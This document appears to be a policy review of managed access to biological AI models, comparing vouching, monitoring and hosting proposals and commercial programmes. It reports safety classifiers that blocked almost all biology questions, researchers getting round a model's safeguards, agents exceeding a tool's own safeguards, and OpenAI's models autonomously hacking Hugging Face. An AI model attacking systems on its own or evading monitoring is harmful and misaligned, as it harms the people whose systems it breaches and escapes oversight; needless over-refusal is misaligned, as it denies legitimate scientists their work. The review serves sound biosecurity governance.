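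1. Vouching. A researcher applies through their own institution, which confirms their identity and the purpose of the work. The host keeps a list of institutions whose word it accepts, and both check government lists of barred people and organisations.
2. Output screening. The host compares each generated sequence with known pathogens. If a vaccine developer produces something that resembles an influenza protein, a reviewer would probably allow it. The same result from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria (parts of the cell that supply energy) would lead to an investigation.
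3. Monitoring over time. Software looks for a pattern of small warning signs that no longer fits the stated project. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

Each host would hold its own models and see its own logs. Universities would do most of the vetting, presumably at their own expense. The scheme needs no new law, since a host can put the conditions in its terms of service.

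This approach assumes that universities know their staff, that their existing committees can judge this kind of work, and that the threat of losing access will make universities careful. Experience with other systems gives reason to doubt these assumptions. UK Biobank's contracts did not stop people at two Chinese hospitals from using colleagues' logins, and prosecutors blamed the anthrax letters on a scientist whose institute would have vouched for him.

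Feldman and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program as a precedent because institutions control day-to-day access to pathogens under it. But the FBI also checks every individual in that programme. A university that could consult only published lists might miss some people the FBI checks would catch, because most criminal records are not on such lists.

Vouching makes it harder for applicants to try one institution after another, because they need a post or a sponsor at each. But the total risk grows with the number of trusted institutions. If each had a 0.1% chance a year of vouching for someone malicious, a host that trusted 300 institutions would have a 26% chance a year of admitting at least one such person. With 50 institutions the chance would be about 5%, but the 250 left out would probably include most of the newer and poorer ones.

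Feldman and colleagues reply that hosts should trust fewer institutions for riskier models, and that screening and monitoring would catch some of what universities miss. An institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access for all its staff. This penalty might backfire, since a university with hundreds of users would have a strong reason to hide problems. They also concede that a government could set up a front institution, and that a patient insider would be hard to detect. For the most dangerous models, they suggest that a federal agency could vet each person, which they consider the most rigorous option and the hardest to arrange.

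### Whether the government should be the host

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US non-profit, published a more sceptical view in September 2025. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025) argued that managed access was not yet the right control for existing tools. Experts had not agreed on which abilities were dangerous, so it was unclear which tools needed restrictions, who should manage them and who should have access. Rivera added that most academic developers could not afford the servers and staff to run managed access and had no special skill in vetting users.

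The amount of computing used in training does not show which models need a host. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, required reports on models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10²³ operations. Rivera notes that AlphaFold 3 was just above this threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, used about 1/470 of the threshold.

Restrictions can also lead scientists to build substitutes. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, researchers complained in an open letter that even the reviewers had been unable to test it. The public server allowed ten requests a day. According to Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, Google DeepMind later released the code. Academic groups also made open versions of both AlphaFold 3 and its predecessor. If the same happened to a hazardous model, anyone could download a substitute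 despite the host's restrictions. However, AlphaFold's imitators could train on public structures, and a model trained on data from a closed enclave would be much harder to rebuild.

Rivera expected riskier tools to arrive fairly soon and wanted the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which have large computers and long experience with classified research, to prepare to host them. To vet users, the paper recommends copying NIH's All of Us programme, in which an institution signs a contract that makes it responsible for its users. Each user takes training, passes an exam and gets approval once, but must set up a separate workspace and describe the research for every new project.

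A year later, Steph Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026), which still gave some support to the view that current tools are not the main worry. This is a reason to avoid restricting many tools now, but a weaker reason to delay building a host, since a secure facility takes years to plan.

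Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing for the Belfer Center at Harvard University, want the government to act now. They cite a review of about 370 biological models by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications described any safeguards. They recommend a federal platform that would host developers' models behind an API, verify users and monitor use in real time. A separate federal office would set standards for biological data, store it and manage access. Congress would make the rules for access and risk levels binding nationwide.

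National rules would remove most of the unevenness within the United States. But every user would then depend on one government's decisions and budget, and would be exposed to funding lapses like the one that slowed pathogen inspections in 2025. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want the government to review foreign access to the most sensitive data, which would probably deepen the distrust that Carter and Butchello's interviewees described. But they recommend making US rules compatible with European ones, which might help allied countries but not others.

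| Proposal | Who holds the models or data | Who vets users | Who sees the logs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Enclaves that meet the Board's rules | The enclave's host | The enclave's host | Congress to build, with users' fees to help run it |
| Carter and Butchello | Developers or platforms, and some users | The developer or platform | The developer or platform | Funders where possible, otherwise developers |
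| Feldman and colleagues | Each host | Universities, with the host deciding which to trust | Each host | Hosts and universities |
| Rivera | National laboratories, for future high-risk models | The laboratories | The laboratories | The federal government |
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | A federal platform for models and a federal office for data | The platform, under national rules | The platform, with serious incidents reported to a federal database | The federal government |

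### Combining weak signs of misuse

Every proposal includes monitoring, but in most of them each host would monitor only its own users, which may not be enough. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures against an AI-assisted attack at least ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, and argues that an attacker could get round any one of them. According to Axios, the measures include managing access to information, blocking access to materials and looking for signs of misuse. An attacker who has to get past several of these barriers may leave a small clue at each one that means little on its own.

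Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a certain kind of odd behaviour is ten times as common among malicious users as among honest ones. If one host notices it, the chance that the user is malicious rises from 0.01% to about 0.1%, which is too low to justify an investigation. If the same person behaves oddly at two model hosts and also places an odd order with a DNA company, the chance is about 9%, assuming the three signs are independent and equally strong, but none of the three organisations could work that out alone.

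Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share a list of people and institutions they have excluded, as banks share information about suspicious customers. This would prevent a banned user from moving to another host, but it would miss someone who stays just below every host's threshold for exclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues would use federated learning to train a shared detector, but it could add up one person's activity at several hosts only if the hosts could tell that it was the same person. That would require a common identity, such as a GA4GH passport.

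The single platform proposed by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would provide most of this automatically, because it would hold the logs for all its models. They also want a law requiring AI developers, cloud companies and research institutions to report unauthorised access, failed safeguards and evidence of misuse to a secure federal database. That would help officials learn from serious incidents, but nobody would report the weak signs in the example above.

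Pooled logs would create privacy and security risks. A company's queries can reveal which drug it is working on, and a record of everyone's queries would be worth stealing. Scientists who already fear being identified might stay away. Hosts could reduce these problems by sending a central reviewer only a risk score under a coded name, and revealing the person's identity if the combined score passed a limit.

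Reviewers would also need to be patient with the people they contact. If 9% of flags were correct, ten of every eleven people flagged would be innocent. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that nobody yet has good records of normal use, so the first detectors would probably raise many more false alarms. It would make sense to start by asking the user a question. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list extra identity checks, temporary suspension and referral to the authorities as further steps.

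### Access for scientists at less established institutions

Carter and Butchello warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, well-known institutions. A scientist at a new laboratory in a poorer country may have few publications, no institutional email address and an employer the host has never heard of. Several interviewees wanted criteria flexible enough for such cases, and one wanted a person, not software, to assess each application.

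The criteria in *Know Your Scientist* could make the problem worse. A host might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research or an existing relationship, and many universities outside the United States would have none of these. Feldman and colleagues would let a trusted institution sponsor an outsider and take responsibility for them. This would help visiting scholars and collaborators, but scientists without contacts at a trusted university would still lack access.

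An appeal may help applicants from unfamiliar universities less than others. Suppose a host wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants from famous universities and 30% from unfamiliar ones. If an appeal panel made mistakes at the same rates, independently of the host, 0.25% of the first group and 9% of the second would still be refused. But the panel would probably look at the same publications and employer, so the second figure would stay closer to 30%. Panel members who know the applicant's region could correct more of these mistakes than members who only reread the same form.

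Restricting data also affects research groups unequally because, as Rivera points out, a wealthy group can produce its own data or negotiate special access, while a poorer one must do without. An enclave with low fees would reduce that gap, and one participant in Carter and Butchello's project stressed that legitimate users should pay little or nothing. A host could afford this for small jobs, such as scoring mutations, but training a new model inside the enclave costs far more, so a host with a limited budget would have to decide whose projects to subsidise.

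## Hosting arrangements in use or being built in 2026

CEPI is designing a shared platform for vaccine development and plans to leave the data with many separate holders. The largest AI companies now give approved institutions access to models with fewer restrictions on biology, but each company keeps its own model and customers log in to use it. The British government has also announced a laboratory that will rely heavily on these companies' models.

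### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI wants the world to be able to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new epidemic threat. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes a planned system that would bring together data and tools for every stage from tracking a pathogen to applying for a vaccine's approval. The system would be agentic, meaning the AI could plan a task and carry out the steps without a person directing each one. Its users would include scientists, public-health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world. Technical development has only just begun.

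The engine would have a federated data architecture, which presumably means that institutions keep their own data and the system accesses it there. The same access rules would apply to all users. CEPI would sort data and tools into tiers by how much they could help someone do harm, with stricter checks for higher tiers. The same tiers would protect clinical records, human genomes, companies' trade secrets and data that countries share under international agreements. People who need access to everything would sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners. CEPI is also considering an autonomous biosecurity agent, a separate AI program that would monitor the whole system and flag possible misuse.

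The data would therefore be stored in a distributed way, while the access rules and much of the monitoring would be central. Carter and Olsen do not say where the models would run, and they expect the details of the safeguards to change.

An agent that can reach every institution's data weakens the protection from partitioning that data. Suppose ten institutions each hold a tenth of the data, each has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, and a leak of all the data would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 1 unit a year. If the agent can log in to all ten, and an attacker has a 1% yearly chance of taking control of it, the expected harm doubles to 2 units a year. CEPI could avoid most of the added harm by limiting the agent, for each task, to the data that the user who set the task is allowed to see.

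Agents also make it harder to judge tools one at a time. Chan and colleagues report that a model that can plan and use other tools can be more capable than the model alone, and can provide help that the model's own safeguards would have blocked. CEPI intends to assess the risk of each dataset and model it adds, but it would also need to test the combined system. It has asked RAND to help identify how people might misuse the engine.

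In March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's Africa office held a two-day workshop in Nairobi. Participants discussed, among other questions, who should count as a trusted user. They wanted these decisions to depend on context and respect equitable access. They also wanted the people overseeing the decisions to be representative, open about how they work, and trusted.

CEPI wants clear, objective criteria set in advance, which are hard to reconcile with decisions that depend on context. A rule that every user must have published papers is easy to apply, but it could exclude the staff of a district laboratory who have just sequenced the first samples from an outbreak. If reviewers can make exceptions, they can admit the laboratory's staff, but they might also admit their friends. CEPI could fix in advance what each applicant must prove, such as their identity, employer and purpose,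 and let reviewers who know the region decide what evidence is good enough.

The plan resembles the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for managed access. The similarity is weak evidence that the approach is right, because Sarah Carter helped write both documents and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio supported both projects.

### OpenAI's life-science models

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April 2026. Unlike the biological AI models discussed so far, it is a language model that reads and writes ordinary text, analyses data and operates scientific software. OpenAI made version 5.5 by training its general model GPT-5.5 further on life-science material, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Customers use it through OpenAI's chat service, coding tool or API, and OpenAI keeps the weights.

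General models often refuse advanced questions about biology because their users are not vetted. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer such questions, although it is still meant to refuse requests that would clearly help someone build a weapon. The company's main safeguard is to limit who can use the model. When it released the model in June, it did not run the automatic filters that, in its widely available models, block suspicious answers while those answers are being generated. A malicious user who got through the vetting would therefore face fewer obstacles than a member of the public using GPT-5.5.

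OpenAI now offers two tiers of access, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery covers everyday work, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. Research covers more advanced biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Research is monitored less strictly than Discovery, but an institution with Discovery access must pass another review before it can use the Research tier.

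Access to GPT‑Rosalind began with large US customers. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A separate plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities. OpenAI also has a scheme that lets vetted organisations use its general models for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* explains that the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before loosening the usual safeguards.

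The Rosalind Biodefense programme offers free access to developers of defensive tools, such as software that screens DNA orders or models how epidemics spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also announced access for selected US government bodies and allies. The first partners included CEPI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Rivera wanted the Department of Energy's national laboratories to prepare to host risky biological models, but Lawrence Livermore, which is one of them, takes part in this programme as a user.

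### What a customer institution must do itself

OpenAI vets the institution and leaves it to choose the individual users. The two sides share the work roughly as follows.

| Task | OpenAI | Customer institution |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the institution | Reviews its mission, planned use, governance and security, and checks that a business is genuine | Applies through an authorised member and accepts the terms |
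| Choosing users | Requires that each user has a legitimate need | Selects and trains people, and removes them when they no longer need access |
| Monitoring | Looks for signs of misuse with software and, where available, specialists | Guards against misuse by its own staff |
| Responding to a problem | Can ask questions, restrict access or end it | Fixes the weaknesses that OpenAI identifies |

This is close to the vouching that Feldman and colleagues propose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same argument at an event in June, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. He said drug companies already handle dangerous material under their own protocols, so "we can piggyback on those protocols". An established company probably knows its staff better than a distant host could. But protocols for handling viruses in a laboratory do not prevent a scientist from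 lending a colleague a password, which is how unvetted people got into UK Biobank's platform.

Small mistakes in an institution's settings could also admit the wrong people. Administrators of large workspaces turn GPT-Rosalind off for ordinary members and on for a role they give to approved users. A user with two roles gets access if either role allows it. An administrator who reuses an old role without checking its settings might therefore open the model to a whole department. OpenAI might not notice, because the new users would look like approved ones.

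Customers may use the model only for internal work and may not build it into a product for outsiders. This stops one approved company from becoming an unofficial host for others. OpenAI also does not extend its approval of one university department to the rest of the university.

GPT-Rosalind differs from an enclave mainly in how results leave the system. An enclave's staff check results before releasing them, but GPT-Rosalind's answers go straight to the customer's computers. OpenAI can investigate afterwards and close the account, but it cannot retrieve answers already sent.

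### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic releases its most capable model as both Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, and Fable 5.2, which is generally available. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards, which block or limit Fable's help in risky fields.

The blocking works through classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky requests or answers. When Fable 5 came out, they stopped almost every biology question, and a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained the classifier in August, which cut switches to the less capable model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch, so Fable 5 remained of little use to professional biologists.

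Later that month Anthropic enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, which it was developing with the US government. In September it announced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which the news site Arab48 described as covering drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing. For approved users, the safeguards on several of Anthropic's models allow more biology work.

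This design makes it easy to widen access because Anthropic can change a customer's safeguards without moving or retraining anything. But the weights behind the public version are as dangerous as those behind the restricted one. A thief who copied them from any server would have the model without its classifiers, so Anthropic must protect every copy it runs as if it were the restricted model. A company with many users probably runs copies in several data centres, so even a single host can have many copies to protect.

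Anthropic keeps users' conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them for misuse. If someone spread suspicious questions over six months, these records would contain only the latest month's questions, unless the company had flagged the earlier ones. Anthropic is also developing a system that would keep the records on the customer's own computers and run its monitoring software there. This would help drug companies keep their research secret, but it could also make investigators depend on the customer's records, which is a problem if the suspect works for that customer.

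Judging a user's intent is difficult even with good records. In September, Anthropic said it had found cases in which people's use of its systems could have contributed to biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the claim met with some scepticism.

Google DeepMind also vets users before giving them access to its models' more advanced abilities, and has a team that reviews suspicious activity, according to The Irish Times. It is only partly a central host, because it keeps its general models to itself but gives the weights of AlphaFold 3, a specialised biological model, to academics who qualify.

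### Several central hosts without common rules

Each company is a central host for its own model, with the weaknesses of central hosting. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The order followed a report that researchers had got round Fable's safeguards to find software flaws. That report did not concern biology, but scientists using either model for biology lost access too.

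Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations with the government's approval. Scientists in Nairobi or London had no say in these decisions. With better identity checks, a host would already have known its users' nationalities and could have suspended only some accounts.

The companies look like a federation without common rules. Their models differ but can do much of the same work, so a malicious applicant may need approval from only one company. If three companies each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving such an applicant, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. No company sees the questions a user asks the other two.

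### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit organisation that will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will work with the government's public-health, animal-health and defence science agencies, and the medicines regulator.

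The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to another £200 million between them:

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with access through Rosalind Biodefense |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly access to its models |
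| Basecamp Research, a British AI company | Access to its biological AI models and expertise |

Up to two-thirds of the £300 million will come as services from two AI companies. Much of this is credit for using models that the companies host, so the laboratory will probably begin as their customer. Its staff would presumably have to meet each company's conditions, and the companies could see at least some of what the laboratory asked. The government might be uncomfortable with this arrangement for national biosecurity work.

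The announcement does not specify where the models will run. Basecamp's are the most similar to the biological AI models in this debate, and the laboratory could use them through an API, a copy on its own computers or something in between. It could also use OpenAI's computing credits to train its own models. If it trained one on dangerous viral data, it would become a host and would need the same vetting, logs and output checks as an enclave. The Cabinet Office has not said who would approve users from partner agencies or inspect the laboratory. It plans to give details of a scientific advisory committee later.

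These decisions would be easier to make before the first model arrives, because the laboratory would struggle to prove later that it had deleted every copy its partners had sent.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into it autonomously, according to The Irish Times. The breach added to worries among AI executives and biosecurity experts that biology could be the next field at risk. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops tests of AI models, thought the next year could bring another disruption on that scale or a serious incident with a biological weapon.

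Adding a hazardous model to a hub's general collection would expose the model to attackers who came for something else stored there.

Anyone can already download most models on such a hub, so an intruder could do more harm by copying private files or altering files that other people download. A host for hazardous models would be safer on its own system, with few other services and no public access. The breach also showed that AI agents can attack a system without a person directing each step. Any host that lets users run agents inside its enclave, as CEPI's plan might require, has to guard against attacks from inside.

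### What anyone can already download

A host can withhold only what its model does better than the tools anyone can download. Those tools already cover much of biology. ESMFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, RFdiffusion can design proteins that attach to a chosen target, and Evo 2 can generate stretches of DNA a million letters long. Chan and colleagues report that almost as many AI tools for biology appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. They cite a survey that examined 57 advanced tools closely and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

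Chan and colleagues cite studies in which Evo 2's generated DNA lacked the long-range organisation of real genomes, and in which its working viral genomes stayed close to known ones. But further training on data from only 110 harmful viruses restored some of Evo 2's missing ability and gave it a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. The ability available to anyone therefore includes what a competent team can add to an open model, and it cannot fall, because nobody can recall the copies.

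On some tasks, free software outperforms restricted models. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on designing DNA sequences that bind transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, and compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free program. The model won about 14% of the comparisons, and OpenAI had decided that 80% would indicate significant ability. It did better at finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, where it solved 53% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 44%. Restricting GPT-Rosalind therefore seems to withhold mainly help with reasoning and laboratory work, while the ability to design sequences is already widely available.

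The value of that help to an attacker is uncertain. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices using language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices who had only the internet. But in a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Newer models may do better. An attacker can also combine a free design program with a general language model, so testing either one alone could understate the risk.

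The value of an enclave depends on how much more the hosted model would help an attacker than open tools would. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success with open tools and a 3% chance with the hosted model, stealing the model adds 2 percentage points. If a new open model raises the first figure to 2.5%, the theft adds only half a point, but the enclave costs as much to run as before. A host should therefore regularly compare its models with the best open ones and stop guarding any that no longer give an attacker much advantage over them.
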